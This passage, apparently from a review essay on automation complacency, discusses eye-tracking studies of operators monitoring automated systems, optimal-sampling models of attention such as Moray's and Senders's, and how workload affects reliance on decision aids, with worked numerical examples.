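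In both studies, the experimenters told people beforehand that the automation would miss some events, so the first miss should not have been a complete surprise. Such a warning might weaken a first-failure effect that would be strong in ordinary work, where operators may go years without hearing that the system has ever been wrong.

Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure sessions can't settle the question, although people sometimes cite them in support. About half of the busy participants missed the failure, but there was no later failure in the session to compare it with. A proper test would need a long run without failures, a failure that every participant learns about, and a second failure after another long run. It would also need a manual group with the same tasks, because people may get better at finding faults through practice.

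## Where operators look while they multitask

An operator who misses an automation failure may not have looked at the gauges in time, or may have looked without noticing the failure. The task battery records no key press in either case. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, only the first case is complacency, so researchers have used eye trackers to tell the two apart.

An eye tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking, often hundreds of times a second. Eyes scan a display in a series of stops, called fixations, which each last a few tenths of a second, and they jump from one stop to the next. Researchers divide the screen into areas, such as the gauges and the tracking window, and record which area each fixation falls in.

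### Dwell time and entropy

Dwell time is the share of viewing time that a person's eyes spend on one area. Most studies in this field use it, but it doesn't show when the person looked. Suppose one operator looks at the gauges for six seconds once a minute, and another looks for one second every ten seconds. Both have a dwell time of 10%. A fault on the battery lasts ten seconds. If both operators recognise a fault on sight and respond at once, the second catches every fault, because she never looks away for more than nine seconds. The first looks away for 54 seconds at a time and catches about 27%.

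Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe neglect latency, the time between looks at an area. Another measure is whether a pilot looked at an indicator after it changed.

Gaze entropy measures how widely and how unpredictably a person spreads her looks. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, used two versions. Stationary entropy depends only on the share of looks that each area gets:

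$$H_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share for area $i$ and $n$ is the number of areas. An operator who gives 80% of her looks to the tracking, 15% to the fuel and 5% to the gauges has an entropy of 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.88 bits. If she divided her looks equally, it would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three areas.

Transition entropy also takes account of the order of the looks:

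$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a look at area $i$ leads to a look at area $j$. An operator who always goes from tracking to gauges to fuel and back to tracking divides her looks equally, so her stationary entropy is 1.58 bits. Her transition entropy is zero, because each look tells you where the next one will be. If she chose at random between the other two areas each time, it would be 1 bit.

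Neither number depends on which area gets the most looks. Someone who directed 80% of her looks at the gauges could also score 0.88 bits, so you can't infer complacency from low entropy without also knowing where the person was looking.

### Controllers who missed a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a planned system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. A computer aid warned them about conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was unreliable, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without the aid.

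The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with automation than without it, which comes close to meeting the definition of complacency. Because these controllers were compared with themselves, the result does not just reflect some people being less attentive than others. The study also used professionals, whereas most experiments on the battery have used students.

The evidence comes from a single conflict, though. It could be reasonable to look at a radar screen less often when a computer is helping, and a controller might have missed that conflict even if they had looked a few more times.

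### When steering gets harder

If competing tasks cause people to miss failures by drawing their eyes away, people should spend less time looking at the gauges when steering is harder. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) tested this on the battery with undergraduates, who steered by hand while an alarm that was 70% reliable helped them watch the gauges. When steering was harder, they looked at the gauges less. They also reported less trust in the alarm, both in how well it performed and in how it worked, although its reliability had not changed.

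These students checked less even though their trust had dropped, which does not fit easily with the usual account of complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because they trust it too much. The researchers attributed the drop in trust to busy people seeing less of what the alarm does and so misjudging it.

In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with fuel management added, and analysed data from 34 people. They also gave each person a steering target based on their own practice score. Half the participants had a loose target, somewhat worse than their practice average, and half had a strict one, somewhat better. Each person did a 20-minute block with easier tracking and another with harder tracking.

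| Measure | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time on tracking | 32% | 46% |
| Dwell time on fuel | 45% | 36% |
| Dwell time on gauges | 13% | 11% |
| Average response time to a true alarm | 2.83 s | 3.34 s |
| True alarms handled wrongly | 6% | 9% |
| Trust in the alarm's performance (5 to 60), loose target | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Trust in the alarm's performance (5 to 60), strict target | 42.8 | 42.8 |

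People again looked at the gauges less when tracking was harder, but most of the extra time they spent on tracking came from looking less at the fuel display. The steering target had a larger effect than the difficulty. People with the strict target spent 51% of their time on tracking and 10% on the gauges, compared with 27% and 14% for people with the loose one. An instruction to focus on other tasks, like the one in the 1993 experiments, could therefore explain some neglect of the gauges.

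The trust ratings do not fit very well with the researchers' explanation that seeing less of the alarm lowers trust. Harder tracking lowered trust only in the group with the loose target, yet there was no clear sign that it affected gaze differently in the two groups. If the explanation were right, trust should have fallen in both. Sato and colleagues suggest that people with the strict target had too little attention left for the alarm at either level of difficulty.

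People may also have spent most of the dwell time responding to alarms and very little of it checking the gauges in between. Each block had 40 alarms, 28 true and 12 false, so a dwell time of 13% works out at about 3.9 seconds per alarm, and 11% at about 3.3 seconds. A true alarm took three mouse clicks to deal with, and a false one took two. People had little reason to check the gauges between alarms, because the alarm never missed a fault. The experiment is good evidence that task load changes where people look, but it could not test whether they miss silent failures as a result.

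An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, without the fuel task, gave less clear results. The experimenters told half of the 40 participants that they would have to repeat the session if they did badly. Harder tracking did not clearly change dwell time on the gauges, and participants rated the two levels of difficulty as almost equally demanding. Under harder tracking, trust in the alarm's performance fell slightly among participants who were not threatened with a repeat and rose slightly among those who were. Neither change was clear on its own, but the difference between them was, so load does not simply lower trust.

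In a third experiment, Sato and colleagues replaced the fuel task with the radio task and played each person either 4 or 16 messages in a 20-minute block. People looked at the gauges less when tracking was harder, and at the radio display more when there were more messages. Cui and colleagues reanalysed these eye movements using two kinds of entropy, one measuring how widely people spread their looks and the other how unpredictably they moved between places. Both were lower when tracking was harder and higher when there were more messages.

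The paper reports an average stationary entropy of 0.72 with easier tracking and 0.58 with harder tracking, and the same two values for more and fewer messages, respectively. The repeated values are probably correct, although they look like a copying error. Based on the paper's F ratios, two equal differences would both give an effect size of 0.21, which is the value the paper reports for each.

Cui and colleagues argue that people with more messages were scanning the radio display in anticipation, not merely reacting to each message. Simple reaction remains a good explanation, however. They say that 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each could hardly affect a 20-minute average, but those messages add up to six minutes, or 30% of the block. They also argue that reacting to messages would make eye movements more predictable, but that is true only for someone who knows when the messages arrived,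 and the entropy formula does not include that information.

Whether entropy drops also depends on what else is on the screen. In the 2022 experiment, harder tracking moved a lot of gaze from fuel to tracking, but the entropy calculated from average gaze shares barely changed, from about 1.43 bits with easier tracking to 1.40 with harder tracking.

### Several displays and very few failures

The alarm in these experiments was wrong 30% of the time. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), Yamani, who co-authored several of the experiments, describes error rates of about that size as unrealistically high. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have studied more reliable systems, with people supervising three automated displays at once.

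In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. People detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm draws attention.

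Yet they divided their gaze about equally among the three displays throughout the experiment, and their detection rates hardly differed between displays. If the displays handled equal numbers of events, the least reliable one would fail six times as often as the most reliable, and according to models of optimal looking, it should generally get more attention. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people start out by trusting or distrusting a system as a whole. It is also possible that the participants never worked out which display was worst, since they missed many of the failures.

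Reliability can also vary with the situation, as when a sensor works well by day and badly at night. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied this kind of automation in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. An operator who knows which situations cause trouble can check the automation mainly in those situations, so her average dwell time could be low even if she monitors well.

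In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people watched three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made just two mistakes, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of people correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

People who detected the failures spent longer looking at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern than those who did not. This pattern could be partly a result of detection rather than a cause of it. The researchers measured scan complexity over the two minutes centred on the failure, so half of that period came afterwards, and people who have just noticed a false alarm will probably look around more.

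Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among people who did not. This supports the idea that poor monitoring can produce high trust, as well as result from it.

Karpinsky and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which people who looked less also trusted less. One explanation is that frequent errors make a busy person doubt an alarm even if she has no time to check each one, whereas a single silent miss affects her trust only if she catches it. The kind of error alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Karpinsky and colleagues found similar trust whether the alarm's errors were misses or false alarms. How often the automation fails may matter more.

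### Looking without seeing

Duley and colleagues (1997) found that people still missed automation failures when the gauges were laid over the tracking task, so that anyone looking at the circle they were steering was also looking at the gauges. The study directly tested a simple account that mostly fits the evidence so far, in which people miss failures because other tasks draw their eyes away.

This is a stronger test than Singh's, in which the gauges were still separate from the tracking task. It suggests that where operators look is only part of the problem. But an overlaid display is also more cluttered, so a straying pointer might be hard to see even for someone looking for it. The result is therefore most convincing if people who monitor manually can find the same faults on the same display.

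Pilots can look straight at a problem and not act on it. Mumaw and Billman describe a 2007 study of 20 pilots flying a simulated Boeing 747-400. The researchers put the autopilot in a mode that would stop the aircraft from starting its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the correct mode was on before they reached that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

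Those nine pilots may have made different mistakes. Some may have looked at the mode without registering it. Others may have read it correctly but not known what the aircraft would do in that mode, and many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. Looking more often would not help a pilot who misunderstands how the autopilot works.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) reports on 60 people who took part in a simulated landing with a truck on the runway. Those with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck. The miss rate with full automation was not significantly different from the rate when flying by hand, so misses did not simply increase with automation.

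Kennedy also cites four studies in which people who noticed an unexpected object did not look at it significantly longer than people who missed it. In the landing experiment, people with more dilated pupils were more likely to notice the truck. Pupils widen with mental effort, among other things, so pupil size may provide information about attention that gaze direction does not.

A faulty gauge on the battery is less unexpected than a truck on a runway, because the experimenters usually warn participants that the automation will miss some faults. But a person who knows that faults will occur can still be thinking about the fuel, listening to a complicated radio message or daydreaming while she looks at a faulty gauge. Studies such as *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* look for signs of disengagement in the eye movements of people with a supervisory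 task.

Eye tracking can also make people seem less attentive than they are. Pilots notice some changes, particularly movement, in their peripheral vision, and a tracker does not record this unless they then look directly at the change.

These results complicate the definition of complacency. If "monitoring" means looking at the gauges, Duley's participants were monitoring constantly and were not complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's account is about attention, and a person can look at something without attending to it. But if the only evidence that she wasn't attending is that she missed the fault, the reasoning is circular in the way Flach described.

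Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately. One method Mumaw and Billman recommend is to hide the display for a moment and ask the pilot for the current value of, say, airspeed. An experimenter could do the same with a gauge on the battery. If a participant had just looked at the gauge but could not say where the pointer was, they would have looked without attending, whether or not a fault had occurred.

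### Stated trust and actual monitoring

Evidence is mixed on whether a questionnaire about trust can identify people who are likely to miss failures. In Bailey's dissertation, people who reported more trust were poorer monitors. But in *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), trust appeared to have little effect on how well people monitored. Participants did three 30-minute trials on the battery with automation that was 50% or 90% reliable, and they monitored less well when the automation was more reliable.

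Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, asked 17 military aviators how much they trusted automation in general and how much they trusted the system they had just used. Neither answer predicted how much they used the automation on the Army's version of the battery. The study did not measure where the aviators looked, and with only 17 participants it could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

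A weak link between trust and behavior should not be very surprising. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish trusting a system from acting on that trust, which also depends on the risks of the situation. Task load can affect whether operators act on their trust, too.

People who trust a system may also look at it less, while others may come to trust a good system because they have looked at it a lot. The first effect produces a negative correlation between trust and looking, and the second a positive one. If a study includes both kinds of people, the effects can largely cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even though trust matters to everyone in it. A single trust rating at the end of a session cannot separate the two effects, because by then the person has also seen or missed the automation's mistakes.

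The two trust questionnaires in Sato and colleagues' 2022 study also gave different results. One asked separately about the alarm's performance, workings and purpose, and participants rated its performance lower when the tracking task was harder. The other, a widely used list of 12 statements such as "I am wary of the system", showed no effect of load. Kohn and colleagues also reviewed attempts to infer trust from gaze and found inconsistent results for scan patterns.

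## When looking away is reasonable

An eye tracker can show that an operator spent 11% of her time looking at the gauges, but not whether 11% was too little. Neville Moray, a psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer, raised this problem in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray returned to it in 2003. In their view, researchers were calling people complacent for missing failures without first working out how often a sensible person would have looked. Their argument goes roughly like this:

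1. A person can look closely at only one thing at a time, so every look at the gauges takes time from another task.
2. How often a display deserves a look depends on how often something goes wrong there and how much it matters. A reliable display deserves few looks.
3. Unless she looks constantly, some failures will come and go between looks.
4. So a person who looks exactly as often as she should will still miss some failures.

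To show complacency, a researcher therefore needs evidence that a person not only missed a failure but also looked less often than an optimal observer would. An optimal observer divides her looks among her tasks to get the best overall result. Moray called people who look more often than this "sceptical" and people who look about as often "eutactic".

This fills a gap in Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, which requires a standard but doesn't specify its source. It also shifts some of the blame to system design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

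The third premise holds only for brief failures. A gauge fault on the task battery disappears after ten seconds, so an operator who checks at sensible intervals can easily miss it. But the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS showed its warning codes for more than 34 hours, so even very infrequent checks would have included a look at them.

### What it costs to catch a fault

Suppose the automation misses two faults every ten minutes, each fault stays visible for ten seconds, and a look takes half a second. An operator who looks every ten seconds catches both faults, and her 60 looks take 30 seconds of the ten minutes, or 5% of her time. If she looks every 40 seconds, she catches a quarter of the faults on average, and her looks take 7.5 seconds, or 1.25% of her time.

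On the busier schedule, she catches 1.5 more faults but spends 22.5 more seconds looking, so each extra catch takes 15 seconds of attention from her other tasks. That figure is the same however often she looks, up to once every ten seconds, so she should look every ten seconds if a catch is worth more than 15 seconds of steering and not at all if it is worth less.

Real operators can't keep to a timer while they steer. If their looks come at random moments, an average of one every ten seconds catches only about 63% of the faults, because some gaps are longer than ten seconds and others are wastefully short. Extra looks then bring smaller and smaller gains, and there is a best rate somewhere in between. Let $\lambda$ be the number of escaped faults per second, $d$ the seconds that each stays visible, $c$ the seconds that a look takes, $r$ the average number of looks per second, and $b$ the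 value of a catch in seconds of attention. The operator's net gain per second is

$$\lambda b\,(1 - e^{-rd}) - rc$$

This is largest when $\lambda b d\,e^{-rd} = c$, and at that rate the share of faults she catches is

$$1 - \frac{c}{\lambda d b}$$

If a catch is worth a minute of attention to the other tasks, the best she can do is this:

| Faults left for the operator in ten minutes | Best average gap between looks | Share of faults caught |
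|---|---|---|
| 16 (no automation) | 2.9 s | 97% |
| 7 | 3.8 s | 93% |
| 2 | 7.2 s | 75% |
| 1 | 14.4 s | 50% |

As the automation improves, an optimal observer's detection rate falls from 97% to 50%, though she is never complacent in Moray's sense. If the automation missed only one fault every twenty minutes, her best strategy would be to ignore the gauges entirely. Most of the experiments treat a lower detection rate with automation than without it as the sign of complacency, but sensible monitoring would also lower the rate.

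The calculation assumes that she recognises a fault in half a second, which is optimistic because all four pointers on the battery are always moving. It also shows why Moray and Inagaki pointed to design. If a fault stayed on the screen for a minute, she would catch every fault by looking once a minute, and each catch would take 2.5 seconds instead of 15.

### Three models of where attention goes

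In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to work out how often people should look at a dial. To follow a signal that contains no frequency above $W$ cycles per second, you need at least $2W$ samples per second. If a pointer's fastest back-and-forth swing takes four seconds, you therefore need to look at it every two seconds. If it takes twenty seconds, you need to look every ten.

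Senders tested this by asking people to watch several dials with pointers that moved at different speeds and to report when a pointer crossed a limit. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, repeated the experiment with a modern eye tracker and closely reproduced the 1964 results. Senders also developed a version of the model in which looks come partly at random, and another that accounts for what the observer already knows, since someone who last saw a pointer close to its limit has reason to look back sooner.

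In the repeated experiment, people's eye movements were a better predictor of how well they detected the crossings than a standard questionnaire about their awareness of the situation. This gives some support to Moray and Inagaki's view that researchers should judge monitoring by where people look.

Senders's basic model, applied literally to the battery, makes the odd prediction that people should look at the pointers just as often when a computer is monitoring them, because the pointers move just as fast. It predicts fewer looks only if you assume that the operator no longer cares where the pointers are and just wants to know whether the computer has missed something. The answer to that seldom changes, so she doesn't need to check often.

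Christopher Wickens's SEEV model covers more of what draws the eye. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In a simple form, the chance that a person looks at area $i$ depends on

$$s\,S_i - f\,E_i + x\,X_i + v\,V_i$$

where $S_i$ is how much the area stands out, $E_i$ is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, $X_i$ is how often the person expects something to happen there, and $V_i$ is how much it matters to her. The small letters are weights. Eisma reports that a 2011 study used the model to predict how pilots divided their gaze in different phases of a flight, and that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation.

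When a reliable automated display sits beside a hard steering task, nearly every term in the formula favors looking away from the display. The operator expects little to happen there, a straying pointer hardly stands out from the others, and the gauges are some distance from the steering window. Meanwhile, the drifting circle in that window moves all the time and needs constant correction. Only value could bring her eyes back to the display, and the instructions in the 1993 experiments told people to concentrate on other tasks. The model also suggests why Singh's central gauges didn't seem to help much, since moving them reduced only the effort of looking at them.

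An optimal observer would choose where to look based on expectancy and value, and would consider effort only to the extent that longer eye movements take more time. She would not look at something just because it was bright. So SEEV can describe someone who looks in the wrong places. A good fit to a pilot's gaze doesn't show that the pilot was looking sensibly. Eisma found that people also use visual shortcuts that the model leaves out, such as judging which of two converging objects is closer to the crossing point.

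The Strategic Task Overload Management model, which Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria published in 2015, describes how people choose between tasks, rather than between places on a screen, when they have too much to do and can only work on one task at a time. People tend to stay with their current task. If they do leave it, they favor tasks that are easier, more interesting, more important or more noticeable.

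Checking a silent gauge is easy, but it is dull and nothing prompts it. An operator who is steering would tend to keep steering, and when she stopped, a visibly low fuel tank would probably get her attention first. The model therefore predicts long gaps between looks at the gauges. When a fault lasts only ten seconds, these gaps matter more than a low total number of looks. Some of them would occur because the operator stayed with her current task out of inertia, which is harder to defend as a sensible use of attention.

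### Do people adjust to how reliable an alarm is?

If people behave roughly like an optimal observer, they should look at the gauges more when an alarm misses more faults. The Berlin experiment tested this with an eye tracker, using alarms that missed between about 6 and 31% of faults. Onnasch and colleagues told the students that the alarm wasn't perfect but not how often it failed, and later asked them to estimate its reliability.

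| Actual reliability | Students' estimate | Gaze on the gauges over three blocks | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | Rose | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 66.8% | Rose | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 72.4% | Steady, somewhat higher than with the two best alarms | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 80.1% | Low and steady | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 87.1% | Low and steady | 137.8 | 129.6 |

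The students adjusted in the right direction. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more as time went on, and ended up watching them about as much as students with no alarm. The groups differed while the alarm was silent, which is when it could have missed a problem. Once the alarm had lit up, its reliability made no clear difference to how much they looked at the gauges, which is sensible because this alarm never gave a false warning.

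It is less clear that they adjusted by the right amount. Onnasch and colleagues wondered in an earlier paper whether people would adapt gradually or simply decide whether to rely on an alarm. The results fit the second possibility slightly better, because people treated the two best alarms similarly even though one missed twice as many faults as the other. But groups of 13 are too small to settle the question.

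Overconfidence in the alarm does not seem to explain the missed faults. Students with the best alarm caught the smallest share of the faults it missed, even though they thought it missed about two faults in 16 when it missed one. In the random-look model above, an optimal observer's detection rate would also fall as the alarm improved, and more steeply than the students' did.

The steering scores count against this defence. The students with the two best alarms spent the most time looking at the tracking task, but by the last block they steered no better than anyone else. Fuel scores didn't differ between the groups either. Moray's argument depends on looks at the gauges making performance worse on other tasks. If the extra time on steering didn't help these students, they could have looked at the gauges more without doing worse elsewhere, and an optimal observer would have done so.

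Onnasch and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that the students were already steering as well as they could, so the extra attention could not improve their score. The attention may also have made steering feel easier without making it more accurate, though workload ratings fell over the session in much the same way whichever alarm the students had.

Some alarms may be bad enough to make people look too much. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 22 studies and estimated that automation that is less than about 70% reliable, give or take five points, leaves people worse off than no automation. In a 2005 experiment with simulated drones, people looked at a task more when its alarm missed 40% of events than when they had no alarm, but they still did worse at it. These people fit Moray's description of the sceptic.

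Onnasch and colleagues took the worst alarm in their experiment as further evidence for a limit near 70%, because it did not reduce how much students looked at the gauges. That seems to undervalue the alarm. Students and alarm together caught 91% of faults, compared with 73% for students working alone. The students with the alarm looked at the gauges about as much and, by the end, steered about as well. Onnasch and colleagues' worry about time is reasonable, since the experiment lasted only half an hour and this group's steering got worse over the session while everyone else's improved.

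### Comparing people with a calculated optimum

These results don't show how often the Berlin students should have looked, because Onnasch and colleagues compared groups with each other, as did Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. Researchers appear to have scored data from only one of the complacency experiments described so far against a calculated optimum. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from that earlier experiment.

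People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimal observer would, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this improvement does not fit complacency, which people usually describe as setting in with experience.

Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency requires only that monitoring be worse than a standard, not that it decline over time, and these participants met that condition at least at first. But their improvement suggests that they were still learning the task. That is a less critical explanation than complacency, though they still missed the failures.

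More surprisingly, the best way to divide attention in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the premise that people should look less often at reliable displays. The operator with a timer shows how this can happen. As long as catching a fault justifies the looks it takes, she should look every ten seconds whether the automation misses two faults or seven, but the operator who looks at random should look less often when it misses fewer. So even on a simple laboratory task, whether it is reasonable to look less at better automation depends on what the model assumes about how people time their looks.

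The 1993 results are hard to defend on either assumption. People with variable automation had about 4.5 escaped faults per block on average, and people with constant automation had either two or seven. An optimal observer's detection rate for 4.5 faults should equal the rates for two and seven or fall between them. But the variable group caught 82%, far more than people at either constant level. If 33% was the best rate for someone with two faults per block, then by the random-look formula someone with seven should have caught about 81%. Unless the groups were too small to show a very large difference, at least some of these people were looking too little, or looking without noticing.

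### What operators know and what they stand to lose

An optimal observer knows how often the automation fails, but operators usually have to guess, and a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ events without a failure, you can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 events without a failure, for example, the rate could still be close to one in a hundred.

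Even that assumes she would have noticed a failure, and the battery gives no sign of the ones she misses. If the automation catches 14 faults in 16 and she notices a third of the rest, it will look about 95% reliable to her instead of 87.5%. Looking less therefore makes the automation seem more reliable, which makes it seem reasonable to look even less. The Berlin students didn't make this mistake, perhaps because the experimenters had warned them about the alarm, but few people get such a warning at work about a system that has run well for years.

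People can draw conclusions from very short records. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in May 2015, in which a team of track workers walked back from a site while trains were running. They had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be fine after lunch. The article favours a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the word "complacency" with two questions: whether the person saw the risk and, if so, whether she accepted it. In the formula, missing the risk is a mistake about $\lambda$, and accepting it is a judgement about $b$.

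The value of catching a fault, $b$, also depends on whose interests are considered. A student in an experiment loses nothing by missing a gauge fault, so the best number of looks for her may be zero. The experimenter would want her to check the gauge, as would the passengers if the aircraft were real. Under Moray's standard, the right amount of monitoring therefore differs for the operator, her employer and the public.

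The *Royal Majesty* gives a rough idea of how far apart those answers can be. If an officer had spent a minute every hour comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver during the three and a half years when the GPS worked well, the checks would have taken about 500 hours at most. The grounding cost about $7 million, so the checks would have been worth about $14,000 an hour to the company, even ignoring the danger to the people on board. But an officer on any one of those watches would have seen only that the two positions agreed, as they had an hour earlier.

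## How workload changes the decision to rely on automation

A pilot who switches on an autopilot decides to rely on automation, as does a luggage screener who passes a bag because a computer has classified it as clean. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* did not have to decide whether to use the GPS, because it was already running when they came on watch. Deciding to rely on automation is separate from monitoring it, since a pilot can engage the autopilot at the right moment and then fail to watch it.

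Task load may also affect reliance differently depending on whether an aid is always present or must be turned on. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed research on both kinds. People usually relied more on aids that were always present as their work got harder, but several older experiments found that difficulty made no difference when people had to turn the aid on.

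### When a busy person should rely more

Suppose a woman's job is to classify ships on a screen as hostile or harmless, and a computer suggests an answer for each one. The computer is right 85% of the time. Her own answers are right 95% of the time when she has nothing else to do, but 70% when she is busy. For each ship, she either accepts the computer's answer or works out her own. In one shift, she gets 20 ships while she is busy and then 20 while she has nothing else to do.

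| What she does | Right while busy | Right while quiet | Right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides for herself | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| Always accepts the computer's answer | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Accepts it when busy, decides for herself when quiet | 17 | 19 | 36 |

In this example, the operator is right to rely on the computer more when she is busy. She will accept three wrong answers during that time, which someone reviewing her shift might call automation bias, but she would have made six mistakes on her own. She would be wrong to keep accepting the computer's answers once things are quiet, because she would then misjudge two more ships in every 20 than she would on her own, or 20 more over a quiet spell of 200 ships.

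The example leaves out the option of checking the computer's answers. If she and the computer tend to get different ships wrong, checking could give better results than any row in the table, but it takes time, which she lacks when she is busy.

### Trust, self-confidence and risk

Honeywell researcher Victor Riley proposed that people decide whether to use automation by weighing several factors, chiefly their trust in the machine, their confidence in doing the job themselves, their workload and the risk involved. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, took up this account and gave the field the terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for relying on it too little. They warned that these factors interact and that people differ widely, so it is hard to predict whether a particular person will turn a machine on.

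In this account, workload can act indirectly. A hard task may lower a person's confidence in her own performance, and she may then turn to a machine she trusts no more than before. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. The woman classifying ships would follow this rule perfectly if her trust stayed at 85 while her self-confidence was 95 under a light workload and 70 under a heavy one.

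People follow it only loosely. Patton averaged published results and found a correlation of only 0.15 between trust in automation and dependence on it, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. In one of Patton's own experiments, the difference between trust and self-confidence correlated more strongly with dependence, at 0.32. Self-confidence alone had a correlation nearly as strong, at -0.28, so trust added little.

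Riley found that people's self-confidence influenced whether they used automation, although it did not accurately reflect how good they were at the task. A busy person who doesn't realise that her accuracy has dropped to 70% has no reason to change what she does.

### The effort of switching

In a 1993 paper subtitled *Why an "Aid" Can (and Should) Go Unused*, Alex Kirlik pointed out that an aid removes some work but adds the work of setting it up, turning it on and later turning it off. He modelled how a well-adapted operator would use an aid, depending on its design and on her other tasks, and showed that leaving it off could be the best strategy.

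In the ship example, each answer she takes from the computer while she is busy gains her an average of 0.15 correct answers. If setting it up distracts her enough to lose one correct answer, she comes out ahead only if the busy spell lasts at least seven ships. In a spell of five ships, she should leave it off. An observer who saw her, while overloaded, ignore a machine that does better than she does might wrongly conclude that she distrusts it.

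By the same reasoning, it is sometimes reasonable for the operator not to switch back to classifying ships herself. In a quiet spell, she gains an average of 0.10 correct answers for each ship she classifies herself. If she loses one correct answer each time she turns the computer off or on, a quiet spell between two busy ones must last for more than 20 ships before switching increases her total number of correct answers.

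People seem reluctant to switch between levels of automation. Patton cites a 2016 experiment in which people who could choose a level tended to pick one and stay with it. In a 1995 study, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, perhaps because practice had made switching easier.

### Why reliance lags behind the situation

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, offered another reason for people to stay with what they are doing. Decision field theory treats a choice as the result of a preference that builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of choices in which each affects what the person learns next. In a simplified form, without the random variation that the full model includes, trust after experience $n$ is

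$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n$$

where $B_n$ is how capable the person currently believes the machine to be, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly her trust catches up with that belief. Her self-confidence $C_n$ follows the same rule, using her belief about her own ability. She switches to the machine when $T_n - C_n$ rises above a threshold $\theta$, and back to manual work when it falls below $-\theta$. Anywhere in between, she carries on as before.

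Suppose that trust stays at 85, self-confidence has dropped to 70 by the end of a busy spell, $s$ is 0.1 and $\theta$ is 5. When things go quiet, she immediately recognises that she could now be right 95% of the time. Her self-confidence still has to climb from 70 to 90 before she switches, which takes 16 ships. The quiet spell lasts only 20 ships, so she loses most of the benefit of switching back, even though she recognised the change immediately.

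The delay could be longer in practice. While the machine does the work, the operator gets little evidence of how well she would do it herself, so her confidence in her ability may not recover until she tries.

Experiments confirm that people are slow to adjust their beliefs about a machine. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with a computer's advice and estimated its reliability after every answer. The computer sometimes became much better or worse without warning. The students' estimates moved towards its true reliability but never fully caught up. The latest result also strongly influenced their estimates, so a single mistake could make them underrate a good machine. These students found out the correct answer every time, which few operators do at work.

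### Choosing to turn an aid on

Patton ran three experiments on whether people turn on an aid when their work gets harder. In the first, about 150 students sent off trucks as they filled with packages while also matching barcodes. An aid that was 86% reliable could tell them when a truck was full. When the barcodes were harder to tell apart, the students did worse at both tasks and rated their workload higher. But the share who turned the aid on did not differ significantly between the two levels of difficulty (55% and 60%). Their confidence in handling the trucks did not change significantly either.

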